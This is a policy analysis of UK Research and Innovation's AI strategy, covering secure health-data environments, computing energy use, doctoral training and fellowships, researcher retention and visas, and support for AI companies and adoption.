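Some of the most valuable data for AI research, such as hospital scans, tax records and school results, is about people. In a trusted research environment, approved researchers can analyse these records on a secure computer system but can't take them away. The organisation in charge usually removes names and addresses first, and its staff check every table or chart before it leaves the system.

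OpenSAFELY, which researchers at the University of Oxford and their partners built in 2020 to study COVID-19, is a British example of strict controls on data access. It works with the GP records of most people in England. A researcher writes a program using made-up records, and OpenSAFELY runs it on the real ones inside the secure systems that already store them. The researcher receives only checked summaries and never sees an individual patient's record.

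AI makes the final check much harder. Staff can see when a table cell describes only two patients, but they can't inspect a model with a billion parameters that way, and models sometimes memorise parts of their training data. Someone who questioned a released model cleverly enough might recover details of a patient with a rare disease. The safest option is to keep the model inside the secure environment too, but then hospitals elsewhere can't easily use it. Developers can also add random noise during training to hide individual records, though this usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

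Secure environments also tend to have few AI chips, while the national supercomputers have plenty of chips but hundreds of outside users. Zenith will test whether one place can provide both security and plenty of chips. The University of Cambridge's *Zenith* launch report said researchers were starting to build cancer models on the scale of the whole NHS. The AI Centre for Value-Based Healthcare is helping to ensure they use the machine "responsibly and securely", according to HTN's *Supercomputer in Cambridge launches to support health data studies and AI development*. The Roadmap proposes a more general solution, a network of National Supercomputing Centres, the first in Edinburgh, that would run trusted research environments alongside their computers.

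UKRI also wants data to be FAIR, which stands for findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. OpenBind, the drug-binding project, shows why this matters. For its measurements to be useful to a stranger, they need to:

- appear in a searchable catalogue under a permanent reference (findable)
- come with a clear way to obtain them (accessible)
- use standard formats and units, so that software can combine them with other data (interoperable)
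- have a licence and enough detail about the experiment for someone to judge the results (reusable)

OpenBind's data will be open to everyone, but data can be FAIR without being open. Patient records in a trusted research environment can qualify if researchers can find a description of them and learn how to apply for access.

The largest data projects in UKRI's plans for 2026-27 are in health research. UK Biobank, which holds samples and health records from 500,000 volunteers, is due to finish measuring proteins in every volunteer's blood. Our Future Health, a newer study, should reach 3.75 million participants. UKRI lists both under life sciences and general infrastructure, so the AI budget probably did not pay for their data, though AI researchers will benefit from it.

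UKRI also wants to "ensure data providers benefit from their contributions", but does not explain how. A hospital that spends months labelling scans might want a share of any profits, free use of the resulting model, or money for the staff time. Without some reward, it has little reason to do this work, which good AI datasets depend on.

### Energy use

Isambard-AI is a good model for greener computing. Pipes carry liquid coolant directly past its chips, so cooling adds only about 6% to the computer's electricity use. The University of Bristol puts the figure for traditional air-cooled supercomputers at 90% to 100%. It also estimates that the prefabricated design cut construction emissions by about 72%, and says that all of the machine's electricity comes from British renewable sources. The last claim is weaker evidence of an environmental benefit, because a new user who buys renewable power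 from the grid may just leave other customers with more electricity from gas.

Efficient cooling does not reduce the electricity that the chips use, and with overheads already at 6%, it can save little more. Further gains have to come from better chips and software, including the training methods that BOLD is looking for, which would need less computing power. If chips became five times more efficient by 2030, a twentyfold expansion would still use four times as much electricity. UKRI's promise of "more environmentally sustainable" computing is therefore realistic only if it means less energy per calculation. Its aim for facilities to "reduce emissions" is much harder to meet while they grow this fast, and UKRI has set no baseline for either goal.

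The new AI supercomputer could use up to 30 megawatts, which if it ran constantly would be as much electricity as about 100,000 homes use. DSIT allowed potential hosts 500 words to answer its questions about the site and 100 for sustainability and energy efficiency, which suggests that sustainability was a lower priority. The supercomputer would still use little electricity compared with the private data centres that the government wants to attract. The Roadmap forecast that Britain would need at least 6 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity by 2030, 200 times the new machine's maximum, so planning and energy policy will have far more effect on AI's total emissions than anything UKRI buys.

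## Training and keeping researchers

UKRI's third priority area, "Developing AI skills and talent", covers three groups: specialists who build AI, researchers in other fields who use it, and technical staff such as research software engineers, data scientists and ethics specialists. By 2031 UKRI wants more specialists, continuing AI training for researchers in other disciplines, and "commonplace" career paths for technical staff. The strategy gives no figures for these goals, but UKRI's delivery plan for 2026-27 sets a target for at least 90% of UKRI-funded doctoral students to have access to AI training.

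UKRI also wants to keep the people it trains. This is harder, because companies can outbid universities and the Home Office sets visa fees.

### Doctoral places for specialists

UKRI trains many AI specialists in Centres for Doctoral Training, which recruit a group of students each year and teach them together while they do their own research. The first wave had 16 centres with room for 1,000 students over five years, according to Times Higher Education's *UK government names 16 AI doctoral training centres* (2019). UKRI put in £100 million, companies such as Google and Amazon £78 million, and universities £23 million, so each place cost about £200,000.

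In October 2023 UKRI announced £117 million for a second wave of 12 centres at 16 universities. Prices had risen by more than 20% since the first wave, so this was slightly less than the first wave's funding in real terms. The centres admit students to four-year doctorates in five yearly intakes, starting in 2024-25, and UKRI offered to pay the full cost. At £200,000 a place, £117 million would train about 585 people, or roughly ten per centre each year. Companies and universities may add funding, as they did in 2019, but UKRI's money alone would probably train far fewer specialists than the first wave did.

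Many of these students apply AI to another science. For example, the University of Manchester's *University to train next generation of AI researchers in new UKRI Centre* describes a joint centre with Cambridge whose students learn the foundations of machine learning and work on astronomy, engineering biology or materials science. Such training therefore doesn't clearly separate people who build AI from people who use it.

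UKRI set up all these centres before the strategy, in which it promised to "expand" doctoral routes. The clearest expansion so far is a small one at two new fundamental research labs, SOFAIR and BOLD, which each have £2 million to hire at least ten doctoral students, according to UKTN's *UK backs new AI research labs in Oxford and London with £60m*. In its delivery plan, UKRI also promised 5,000 new studentships across all subjects, but did not say how many would be in AI. It plans training in AI hardware and chip design, and up to £25 million for about 100 doctoral students who will learn entrepreneurship alongside research. Those students will start in 2027 and can come from any of the Industrial Strategy sectors.

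UKRI has little time to expand doctoral training before the 2031 deadline. A student who starts a four-year doctorate in autumn 2027 will finish in autumn 2031, so only one more intake can count towards UKRI's outcome. The last students in the current centres will not finish until about 2032.

Doctorates are only one way into AI work. In the UK government's *AI Labour Market Survey 2025 report* (2025), 28% of organisations said that shortages of technical skills had affected their ability to meet business goals. Apprenticeships rose from 3% of AI hires in 2020 to 19% in 2025. Many companies need people who can install and maintain AI systems, and more doctoral places would not help them much.

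### The 20 Turing AI Fellows

On 16 November 2026 UKRI announced 20 new Turing AI Fellows, with more than £39 million in funding. The fellowships are part of UKRI's AI priority programme, so the money probably comes from the £1.6 billion AI budget and would make up about 2.5% of it.

The announcement covered the Pioneer scheme, for newcomers to AI, and a Global scheme, for AI researchers abroad who agree to move to Britain.

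| | Pioneer | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Awards planned | Up to 12 | Up to 5 |
| Awards made | 17 | 3 |
| Longest full-time award | 3 years | 5 years |
| Most UKRI pays per fellow | £1.75 million | £4.5 million |

Only three of the 20 fellows are specialists recruited from abroad. UKRI made five more Pioneer awards than planned and two fewer Global ones, and did not explain why. Perhaps too few strong candidates were willing to move, or the Pioneer applications were better. If every fellow had received the maximum, the awards would have totalled about £43 million, so most of them must be large.

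Most of the projects UKRI highlighted are in other disciplines. Neil Cummins of the London School of Economics will use AI to read more than a million handwritten wills and study how people lived and worked over several centuries. Thiago Sogo Bezerra of King's College London will combine AI with a new detector to measure neutrinos. Nuclear reactors emit these particles in huge numbers, so measuring them could help inspectors monitor a reactor from outside. Jocelyn Monroe of Oxford will use the search for dark matter to develop AI that can reliably spot extremely rare events.

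Pioneer fellows must spend at least half their working time on the fellowship. According to UKRI's *Turing AI pioneer interdisciplinary fellowships (invite only)*, they should be able to lead a team that uses AI well in their own subject by the end, but they are not expected to become leading AI experts. This aim is realistic for a three-year fellowship. However, the training risks losing fellows to industry, because a physicist who has learned to build AI models is more attractive to a bank or a technology company than one who hasn't.

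### What the 90% target measures

UKRI's most concrete promise to researchers who use AI is its target for doctoral students. In its delivery plan, UKRI commits to increasing the share of doctoral students with access to relevant AI training to at least 90% in 2026-27, and to providing routes to more advanced skills.

Access to training is a weak measure of skill. If a university buys an online machine learning course and emails the link to all its doctoral students, they all have access, even if most never open it. A student who completes the course may still overlook data leakage and publish a false result. UKRI could get closer to measuring skill by counting completions, or by giving a sample of students a flawed analysis and recording how many find the fault.

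UKRI has not defined "relevant" either. A historian who wants to transcribe letters needs different training from a chemist who wants to predict reactions, and one general course for both would be cheap but not very useful.

Neither the strategy nor the delivery plan gives a baseline for the 90% target on AI training, although the plan does give starting figures for other targets. For example, UKRI wants to cut the median time for deciding on applicant-led grants from 194.5 days to 180. Without a baseline, nobody can tell whether reaching 90% would be a large improvement. It could well be a small one, since any university with a computer science department probably offers some AI course already.

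The target is still worth having, mainly for students at small or specialised institutions that offer no such training. If UKRI takes on 5,000 new students a year and supports each for about four years, it has about 20,000 at a time, so up to 2,000 could go without training even if it reaches 90%. UKRI should find out who these students are. If they are mostly in the arts and humanities, or at universities with few AI staff, UKRI could meet the target without helping the students who most need it.

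The strategy offers less to established researchers. Seventeen have Pioneer fellowships. The strategy promises the others continuing professional development and wider access to UKRI's training, but sets no target for either. A lecturer who finished a doctorate in 2012 is less likely to have learned about AI than a current student, yet may be supervising that student's work.

### Career frameworks for technical staff

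A research software engineer writes and maintains the programs that other researchers depend on. Universities have usually promoted people for papers and grants, which is a poor way to judge this work. An engineer might spend three years making a climate model run on AI chips, and 50 research groups might use the result, but the papers would carry the climate scientists' names. The engineer's contract may also end with the grant that pays for it, and the next promotion may require becoming a lecturer.

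A recognised career framework would give such people a ladder of jobs, with a title, pay grade and promotion criteria at each step. The engineer could then become a senior or principal engineer for producing reliable, widely used software. Other universities would understand the title, so moving between them would be easier. Data scientists need much the same thing. Ethics specialists, who might check whether patients agreed to a particular use of their scans, are harder to include because few universities employ enough of them to fill each step.

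A framework alone does not create permanent jobs, because these require a central university team whose members move from project to project, and enough money to pay them between grants.

UKRI can't order universities to adopt career frameworks for software engineers, because the universities employ the staff and set the terms. Its strategy promises only to "incentivise" recognised frameworks. But UKRI can attach conditions to its funding, as it did with the *Turing AI Global Fellowships*. To host a fellow, a university had to have at least £25 million in active AI research funding, agree to offer a substantial support package, and submit a statement on how it would choose candidates inclusively. UKRI could similarly refuse large AI grants to universities that have no such career framework.

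UKRI could also apply pressure through Research England, which bases much of its block grant on the results of the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment of university research. Research England could use that assessment to give credit for good technical careers. UKRI also runs its own laboratories and computing facilities, where it could introduce a technical career framework without anyone else's agreement.

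So far UKRI has done less than this. It said in the delivery plan that it would tackle insecure jobs and barriers to promotion for technical professionals, and would pilot ways of considering "people and teams" when it assesses grants. This could lead to requirements, but universities can ignore a pilot. UKRI has also not said how it would judge whether career paths had become commonplace. It could simply measure the share of universities with a published framework and the share of their software engineers on permanent contracts.

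### Where doctoral graduates go

British universities lose AI researchers both to companies in Britain and to universities abroad, and most of the available figures measure only one of these losses. A researcher who moves to Google DeepMind in London leaves academic research but still works in Britain, and UKRI's plans for AI companies depend on such people. A researcher who moves to a Swiss university still publishes openly but no longer works in Britain.

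The best national evidence is a survey of 10,690 people who gained doctorates in 2022-23, about 45% of that year's total. Times Higher Education's *More UK PhD graduates looking overseas for jobs, study finds* (2026) reported that 42% of those in Britain were working in academia 15 months later, compared with about half in earlier surveys. The share in university research jobs fell from 27% in the previous survey to 22%, while the share doing research elsewhere rose from 10% to 14%. The total share in research therefore hardly declined, from 37% to 36%, but more of those jobs were outside universities.

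More British graduates were also going abroad for research posts. Of those working overseas, 44% were in university research, twice the share among those who stayed. This is the more worrying result, because it suggests that some people left to continue in research. However, the survey covers all subjects and took place in late 2024, too early for most students from the first AI centres. Graduates seem to find the degree useful. Vitae's *What do researchers do?* (2026), a policy brief on the same survey, reports that 86% needed a doctorate for their job or had an advantage from it.

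Figures for AI alone are scarce. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Alumni Destinations*, 42% of its biomedical AI centre's former students had gone into industry by autumn 2025, 42% into academia, 11% into research organisations and 5% into healthcare. These percentages exactly fit a group of 19 people, so they are weak evidence. Most of the named employers are British, including the NHS and AstraZeneca, but one is a Swiss university.

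The United States looks similar. NCSES's *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans by sex*, a table from the American science statistics agency, shows that 63% of recipients with a job lined up in 2024 were going into industry and 30% into academia. The table counts temporary research training posts separately, and if nearly all of those are at universities, the split is close to even, as it is at Edinburgh. Losing half of new AI researchers to companies is probably normal for the field rather than a British failure.

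### Pay and visas

In October 2026, the Alan Turing Institute advertised a senior permanent post, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, at £96,000 to £115,000. That is high for public research and well above what BOLD offered its senior researchers. But Times Higher Education reported that 3% of the doctoral graduates in the national survey were earning more than £100,000 after 15 months, though the median was £42,000. Some of these high earners were probably hospital consultants. Others were computing and engineering graduates in their twenties at banks such as JP Morgan, and these are the kind of people UKRI wants to keep.

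Visa costs affect recruitment from abroad. The Royal Society's *UK immigration costs* (2025) compared Britain's upfront visa costs with those of 17 other leading science nations. A five-year Global Talent visa, the main British route for promising researchers, cost £5,941, while researcher visas elsewhere cost £275 on average. A family of four had to pay £21,174 before arriving.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because £5,175 of the single researcher's cost is a health surcharge, and some other countries collect healthcare premiums later. British visas also tend to last longer. But the visa fee alone was £766, nearly three times the foreign average. Chemistry World reported that the House of Lords science committee had strongly criticised the policy earlier in 2025.

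These charges matter most to junior researchers. Unless the employer pays, £21,174 is about half a year's salary before tax for a researcher on £42,000, but it is unlikely to deter a Global fellow with £4.5 million and a support package from a university. Technical staff can also be expensive for universities, because large employers had to pay an extra charge of up to £5,000 over five years for jobs below doctoral level, such as technicians.

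### How far UKRI's remedies go

UKRI's main remedy is the fellowship, which gives a researcher money for a team and several years to pursue an idea. Some researchers value this more than a higher salary. An earlier £46 million round of Turing fellowships, described in the UK government's *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships*, aimed to retain researchers as well as attract them. Mirella Lapata received one in 2021 and is still at Edinburgh, where she is now part of SOFAIR. One case is little evidence that fellowships retain researchers, and the government's list of fellows gives their universities but doesn't show who later left.

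Three recruits from abroad are also too few to change the British labour market, though each may train a dozen others. A separate Global Talent Fund is bringing researchers in many fields to 12 universities and institutes. One of these researchers, Katie Seaborn, is moving to Cambridge from the Institute of Science Tokyo, according to the UK government's *Talent success stories*.

Letting researchers split their time between a university and a company is more promising. Pioneer and Global fellows can hold a joint post with a company, provided they spend at least half their time on the fellowship. UKRI cannot match a company's salary, but joint posts mean researchers don't have to choose between the two employers. However, a professor who spends two days a week at a company has less time for students and may be unable to publish some of the work.

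UKRI's other measures mostly help people move out of universities while staying in Britain. It plans around 25 enterprise fellowships a year for researchers who want to start companies, and promises more industry placements. It also wants more home students, who need no visa, in EPSRC-funded doctorates. These are reasonable ways to supply British firms with researchers, but they won't help a university that has no machine learning lecturers left to teach the next intake.

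The easiest step for UKRI would be to find out how many researchers it is losing. It already requires Turing fellows to report every six months. It could also ask every doctoral centre to publish where its graduates are working, and in which country, two and five years after they finish. By 2031 the data would cover most of the students from the first wave, and UKRI could see whether the people whose training it funded had stayed in the UK.

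## Support for companies and adoption

UKRI's fourth priority area, "Accelerating innovation and adoption for economic growth and societal benefit", aims to help British AI companies grow and to get AI into use in hospitals, factories and offices. By 2031 UKRI wants AI firms to "start, scale and stay in the UK", all eight Industrial Strategy sectors to show measurable productivity gains, and the NHS and the energy, food and climate systems to deploy AI faster and more cheaply.

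Most of the £452 million for AI in bucket three serves the first aim, mainly through Innovate UK. On 19 March 2026, a month after the AI strategy, Innovate UK announced it would concentrate on "deep tech", meaning companies built on a scientific or engineering breakthrough. In UKRI's *New plan to help the next generation of tech businesses thrive* (2026), Innovate UK's executive chair, Tom Adeyoola, said Britain was good at making discoveries and starting companies, but too many of those companies failed, stalled or moved abroad when they tried to grow.

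### From a laboratory to a large company

Suppose a university team has written software that predicts when factory machines will break down. It could get public support at five stages:

1. **Proof of concept.** The team has to find out whether the software works outside the laboratory and whether anyone would pay for it. UKRI plans to award up to £9 million to new projects of this kind in 2026-27, across all disciplines.
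2. **A new company.** Innovate UK is running a Venture Builder pilot to help new spin-outs (companies formed from university research) raise their first significant investment. It has up to £3.75 million, apparently with a limit of £150,000 per company, which would pay for 25 at the maximum.
3. **A grant alongside private money.** In the Growth Catalyst competition, Innovate UK offered at least £100 million to start-ups that also had investment from one of its chosen investor partners.
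4. **A loan.** Innovate UK also lends to single businesses. A loan can cover all of a project's eligible costs, including market testing and the first steps towards production, so it suits a company that expects to have customers soon.
5. **Large-scale finance.** This comes from private funds or the British Business Bank, which invested over £600 million in growing British companies between October 2025 and July 2026, according to the government's response in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Investing in the UK economy* (2026).

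UKRI's budget tables do not divide the £452 million between these stages. The Growth Catalyst money alone roughly equals AI's whole bucket three allocation for 2026-27, so other sectors' budgets are almost certainly paying for part of it. The £452 million could also shrink. Salmon (2026) reported in *Where will the £1bn for world-leading clusters come from?* that an official implied in October that the prime minister's £1 billion for regional clusters would come from buckets two and three.

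UKRI gives very little to the early stages of commercialisation. Its £9 million for proof of concept is about 0.1% of its budget for the year, even though its delivery plan cites an independent review by Hickson that identified gaps in funding before a company exists or has private investors. In the review, which UKRI published, Hickson described the idea that Britain struggles to commercialise research as "increasingly outdated", but called for better access to specialist capital.

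### Oxa, UKRI's own example

Oxa makes software for self-driving vehicles. Researchers at the University of Oxford founded it in 2014, and UKRI uses it to show how its different kinds of funding can help one company over more than a decade.

EPSRC first gave the researchers applicant-led grants to apply the mathematics of probability to robot navigation. A robot's exact position is always uncertain because its wheels slip and its sensors make errors. The software assigns a probability to each of many possible positions and updates these probabilities whenever a camera or laser takes a new measurement. Applicant-led grants now come from bucket one, which is outside the £1.6 billion.

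Innovate UK helped to pay for Oxa's trials of self-driving cars. In 2017 a consortium led by the company, then called Oxbotica, won £8.6 million to develop a fleet and test it between Oxford and London. Investors put $140 million into the company in January 2023. In 2026 it raised another £78 million, including £37 million from the National Wealth Fund, a state-owned investor. Oxa now has more than 300 employees and focuses on repetitive driving in places such as ports, airports and factories.

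UKRI's account is believable, because few private investors would have paid for research on probability in robotics or for an early road trial with no customer. But Oxa has developed slowly, and the state still provided 47% of its latest funding round, 12 years after the company was founded. An AI company that starts in 2027 will be only four years old when UKRI's outcomes are due.

Oxa's history shows that public money can help a company at several stages, but not how often it does. Oxa survived, and UKRI is unlikely to have featured a firm that received the same grants and went bankrupt.

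### Velocity

Oxa's founders had to work out for themselves how to get from one funder to the next. Velocity, Innovate UK's new service, is meant to give promising companies a lasting relationship with people who know their technology. Innovate UK's *Turning breakthrough ideas into industry giants* describes it as account management that can begin at first contact and continue until a company raises substantial capital.

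Companies will be able to apply or be referred. Innovate UK will review them every year and move them in and out of the service according to their progress. It will release funding in stages, starting with small sums while the technology is risky and increasing them as the company proves itself, and will withdraw once private investors take over. For the team with the factory software, an account manager might arrange a trial at a second factory, suggest what to patent, and brief the British Business Bank months before the company needs money. The bank could also send a company that wasn't ready for investment back to Innovate UK.

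In October 2026 UKRI said that Velocity would launch fully in September 2027. Until then, Innovate UK is continuing its older advice service for existing clients and for companies whose grants include it. If spending runs evenly through each year, UKRI will have spent about £146 million of the £452 million, nearly a third, by the full launch.

Staffing is also a risk. Velocity depends on specialists who know every important company in their sector, but UKRI opened a voluntary exit scheme for its staff in the same announcement that confirmed the launch date. Losing a few people who understand AI chips, for example, could damage the service more than a small budget cut.

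Innovate UK also hopes that its backing will reassure investors, who could rely on it for "hard technical due diligence", which means checking that a technology does what its inventors believe it does. This could help smaller funds that have no AI experts. But Innovate UK will look more successful if the companies it has funded attract investment, so investors have reason to be wary of its endorsements. It could win their trust by publishing the results of all the companies it endorsed, including those that failed.

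### Keeping companies and inventions in Britain

Exscientia, which uses AI to design drugs, began at the University of Dundee. UKRI paid for early research, a test of the idea and some of the work of turning it into a company. In October 2021 Exscientia raised $510 million on New York's Nasdaq stock exchange, in what UKRI's *Independent review of university spin-outs published* called the largest ever stock market debut by a European biotechnology company. The success is an awkward one for UKRI because an American competitor, Recursion, bought Exscientia three years later.

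UKRI wants Britain to keep more of the benefit from such companies. In a statement on intellectual property (IP), the legal rights to inventions, designs and software, it says it expects everyone it funds to record and protect useful IP, follow standard terms for spin-outs, and use the IP in ways that benefit Britain. One example it gives is founding a company and "anchoring" it in the country. These expectations are broad enough that a university could meet them while licensing an invention to a foreign company.

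The grant terms matter more, because recipients have to accept them. In its delivery plan, UKRI promised to introduce new terms by November 2026. Business Quarter's *UKRI reviews spinout intellectual property terms* (2026) reports that in September its chief executive, Ian Chapman, called the existing terms "the most liberal of any research investor" in the G7 and said UKRI was reviewing them. UKRI had not published new terms by then and does not appear to have announced any by early December, so it is unclear whether they have taken effect.

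The United States has a stricter rule, which generally requires a company with an exclusive licence to sell a federally funded invention there to manufacture it substantially in the country. A rule like this would suit a new battery better than AI software, which a company can copy to another country in minutes. Much of an AI company's value is also in its staff, who can leave regardless of the grant terms. Strict terms could also put off investors who feared being unable to sell the company.

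The state could also own part of the companies it helps. In October the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee urged UKRI to take more equity stakes and criticised it for worrying too much about holding companies back (Woollacott, 2026, *UK government urged to take stakes in publicly-funded tech firms*). Unlike a rule about location, a stake would give taxpayers a share of the profit even if the company moved. But most young companies fail, and UKRI would need people who can negotiate and manage investments.

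*The UK mustn't stifle overseas investment in bioscience spin-outs* (Lane, 2026) opposed a harsher idea, an "exit tax" on companies that leave, and called for more patient British capital. This is probably the better approach for AI too. A company that needs £200 million will go where it can raise it, and a condition on a £200,000 grant is unlikely to keep it in the UK.

### Three pounds for every pound

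In July 2025 the Public Accounts Committee recommended that UKRI set targets for attracting industry funding, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI needs targets on start-ups and private R&D spending, say MPs* (2025). UKRI now has a target of at least £3 of further investment for every £1 of public money, across its spending on government priorities and on companies.

The target covers the whole AI budget, which would have to attract about £4.8 billion to meet it. Buckets two and three together would have to attract about £47 billion.

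UKRI will count both the money that investors pledge when it awards a grant and later funding such as venture capital. It will count this money over "at least five years". A long period is reasonable for companies like Oxa, but it means a grant from January 2027 may not have a final figure until 2032 or later, after the strategy's 2031 deadline. In the meantime, UKRI will ask applicants how much investment they expect, though they have an obvious reason to be optimistic. It will also track what they receive and use both figures to make projections for its whole portfolio.

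It is less clear whether money from other public bodies counts, because UKRI wrote of "additional investment" in its delivery plan but of "private investment" in October. This makes a large difference for Oxa's £78 million round, which included £37 million from the National Wealth Fund. At three to one, the full sum would match £26 million of earlier grants, while the remaining £41 million alone would match less than £14 million. If UKRI also treated the fund's share as public money that needed matching, the round's own ratio would be only 1.1 to 1.

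A bigger problem is that some of the investment would have come anyway. The ratio UKRI plans to report is:

leverage ratio = private investment ÷ public money

The effect of the public money is:

extra investment per pound = (private investment with the grant − private investment without it) ÷ public money

Suppose a start-up gets a £300,000 grant and £900,000 from a venture capital fund. UKRI can report a ratio of private investment to grant funding of three to one. If the fund would have invested £600,000 without the grant, the grant attracted £300,000, or £1 of private investment for every £1 of grant. If the fund had already decided to invest the full £900,000, the grant attracted no private investment, although the company still had more to spend.

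Private money is plentiful at the moment, at least for the most attractive companies. Lane cited a forecast by the data company Dealroom that British university spin-outs in all fields would raise a record £4.3 billion in 2026. This is nearly as much as the AI line has to attract over five years or more.

The three-to-one target could even make UKRI's choices worse, because the easiest way to reach it is to support companies that investors already want, and those companies need grants least. Innovate UK says it will look for needs that the market cannot meet, and UKRI should hold it to this, even if the ratio falls.

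### Evidence from comparison groups

Innovate UK's own evidence that its support works is weak. It says that companies it has supported several times "consistently outperform their peers", and that small and medium-sized companies working with Catapults, its network of technology centres, grow 50% faster than those that don't. But a company has to survive to win a second or third grant, and an ambitious company is more likely to approach a Catapult, so both groups would probably have grown faster than other companies even without help.

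*Knowledge to Money* (2019), a much better British study by the economists Enrico Vanino, Stephen Roper and Bettina Becker, examined companies that took part in projects funded by the research councils and Innovate UK between 2004 and 2016. It matched each company with similar ones that had received no support. The supported companies' turnover and employment grew about 6% more in the three years after a project, and between 23% and 28% more over six years.

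These effects are substantial, though matching cannot remove every difference between the companies. Two software firms may have the same size, age and past growth, but if only one has a good idea, it is more likely to win a grant. The true effects are therefore probably somewhat smaller.

In *Financing Innovation* (2017), the American economist Sabrina Howell dealt with this problem by comparing small companies that the US Department of Energy had ranked just above and just below its cut-off for research grants. The two groups should be about equally good. An early grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. Larger second grants, of about $1 million, had much less effect.

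Howell's results are about American energy companies, but they support small early grants such as those in the Venture Builder pilot, which are similar in size to the grants Howell studied. The results are less encouraging for the idea that Innovate UK's approval will itself attract investors. Howell concluded that the grants probably worked because companies used them to build prototypes, not because the government had approved the companies.

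Both studies also found larger effects for companies in a weaker position, which were small and less productive companies in Britain and companies short of money in the United States. Innovate UK is instead shifting its support towards the companies with the most potential. This could still be right if creating a few very large companies matters more than modestly improving many, but UKRI should check. It already scores most applicants, so it could follow those just above and just below each cut-off and publish how much investment both groups raised.

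### UKRI and the AI Hardware Plan

Public support may well change the outcome for companies that make AI chips. They have to pay for design tools and a test run at a specialist factory before they have anything to sell, whereas a software start-up can test its product on rented computers.

The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), published on 8 June, is meant to take such companies from research to large-scale sales. UKRI's main role is to help design an AI Hardware Innovation Programme with the UK Semiconductor Centre. The programme will offer early grants, joint research projects and help with prototypes. It shares £120 million with a laboratory set up by ARIA where companies can test new AI chips on realistic work. At least £20 million is for the laboratory, leaving at most £100 million for the programme. The government did not specify how much of this would come from UKRI's AI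 budget, though UKRI lists support for AI hardware among its investments under the strategy.

The government put the plan's total at over £1.1 billion of public and private investment. The main sums are:

| Part of the plan | £ million |
|---|---|
| AI supercomputer with several kinds of chip | 750 |
| Venture fund for hardware companies | up to 150 |
| Hardware innovation, including UKRI's programme | 120 |
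| Skills | 80 |
| Hardware security research | 18 |
| Total | 1,118 |

Two-thirds of the money is for the supercomputer. It is mainly for researchers, but the government also wants it to give British chip companies an early customer. This could help them more than another grant, because a chip that works in a national supercomputer is easier to sell elsewhere. But the government hasn't reserved the chip contracts for British companies, so Nvidia's established competitors could win some of the money.

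The British Business Bank is backing the venture fund, which the American investor Playground Global will run from its first office outside the United States. The investment is the bank's largest in a fund so far. The separate Sovereign AI Fund will also support hardware companies.

Some companies can already raise large sums privately. Fractile, which designs chips for running AI models, announced a £165 million funding round in May 2026, more than the plan's budget for hardware innovation. UKRI's grants are likely to be more useful to a team that has a promising design but can't yet afford a prototype.

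### Getting organisations to use AI

British AI companies need customers, and other British organisations can benefit from AI wherever it comes from. UKRI promotes adoption mainly through sector testbeds and demonstrators, which show other organisations that a product works.

A hospital testbed, for example, could run a tool for reading chest scans alongside its radiologists for six months before anyone relied on it. Staff would learn three things that a good laboratory result doesn't show: whether the tool works with the hospital's scanners and records system, how often it disagrees with a doctor, and whether checking its mistakes takes longer than reading the scans without it.

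The strategy names no testbeds and gives no baseline figures for deployment time or cost. For 2026-27, UKRI plans three programmes on AI and access to data in professional, business and financial services, and £52 million for robotics adoption hubs in manufacturing. The hubs come under its advanced manufacturing programme, so their funding is probably outside the AI budget line.

Regulators can delay a product even when it works. Parliament passed a law in 2024 to allow self-driving vehicles on British roads, but ministers did not expect it to take full effect until the second half of 2027. Ports and factory sites are easier places to start because vehicles there can often stay off public roads. Oxa's technology is part of a project at the Port of Tyne that UKRI presents as a demonstration.

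UKRI can't approve products, but it can involve a regulator from the start of a trial so that the company collects the evidence the regulator will later want. Selling to the NHS can be as slow as getting approval. Lane asked for easier NHS access for spin-outs, which matters because a trial in one hospital does not oblige any other hospital to buy.

Testbeds also do little for an organisation that can't change how it works. If a food factory buys AI that forecasts demand each morning but still sets its production schedule a week ahead, it will get almost nothing from the forecasts. UKRI promises research on business processes and on the other investments that AI requires. This may be one of the more useful parts of the strategy, because better forecasts wouldn't solve the factory's problem.

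Innovate UK's new approach is not very well suited to spreading AI adoption. The strategy aims to spread AI across all eight Industrial Strategy sectors, but Innovate UK is concentrating on six and will work in the other two, financial services and professional services, only where its work on particular technologies involves them. It is also choosing a small number of companies that invent technology, while most of the productivity gains would have to come from ordinary companies that buy it. UKRI's priority programmes could fill this gap, but they would need to measure how buyers fare. They could start by comparing the change in a factory's output per hour after it adopts AI with the change at similar factories that haven't yet adopted it.

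### The success stories from the launch

In its February announcement, UKRI cited three AI products as evidence that its support was "already making a difference to everyday life". All three began before the strategy, and UKRI did not say how much it had paid towards each or what would have happened without its money.

**RADAR** detects faults in the overhead wires that power electric trains. UKRI said RADAR had "transformed railway safety", automatically prevented damage and gone into use across British networks. Widespread use is a good sign, because railway operators would probably not keep a system that constantly raised false alarms. But UKRI gave no figures for faults found, accidents avoided or delays prevented. To support "transformed", it would need to show that wire failures fell more on lines with RADAR than on similar lines without it.

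The **IXI Brain Atlas** has the best evidence. It uses AI to identify more than 150 structures in brain scans, and researchers have used it for over 10,000 patient visits in more than 40 clinical trials. Drug companies need to know whether a treatment slows the shrinking of particular parts of the brain, so repeated use suggests that they find the measurements helpful. UKRI introduced the atlas as a way to help doctors diagnose patients earlier, but its use in trials does not establish this. That would require a study of how often doctors reached the right diagnosis with and without it. UKRI's claim of "microscopic precision" is also hard to believe, since ordinary brain scans show details of about a millimetre.

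The evidence is weakest for Hero Detect, a tool that identifies harmful posts online. UKRI reported only that Nisien.ai, the company behind it, had secured "significant investment" in March 2025 to develop it. This shows that an investor saw promise in the company, but UKRI offered no evidence that the tool had made anyone safer.

UKRI also said that Hero Detect avoids excessive censorship, which is difficult when harmful posts are rare. If 100 of every 100,000 posts are harmful, a tool that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would flag 90 harmful posts and 999 harmless ones. More than nine in ten of its warnings would be wrong. A website's operators would need to know how often Hero Detect misses harmful posts and flags harmless ones on their own site to judge it.

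## Responsible and trustworthy AI

The strategy's fifth priority area, "Championing responsible and trustworthy AI", is meant to produce the kind of evidence that UKRI's three success stories lacked. By 2031, UKRI wants "validated, assured systems" to be operating in regulated sectors, which would include healthcare and finance. It also wants its studies to give policymakers and regulators better evidence, and it wants Britain to help lead on global standards for "safer, greener AI".

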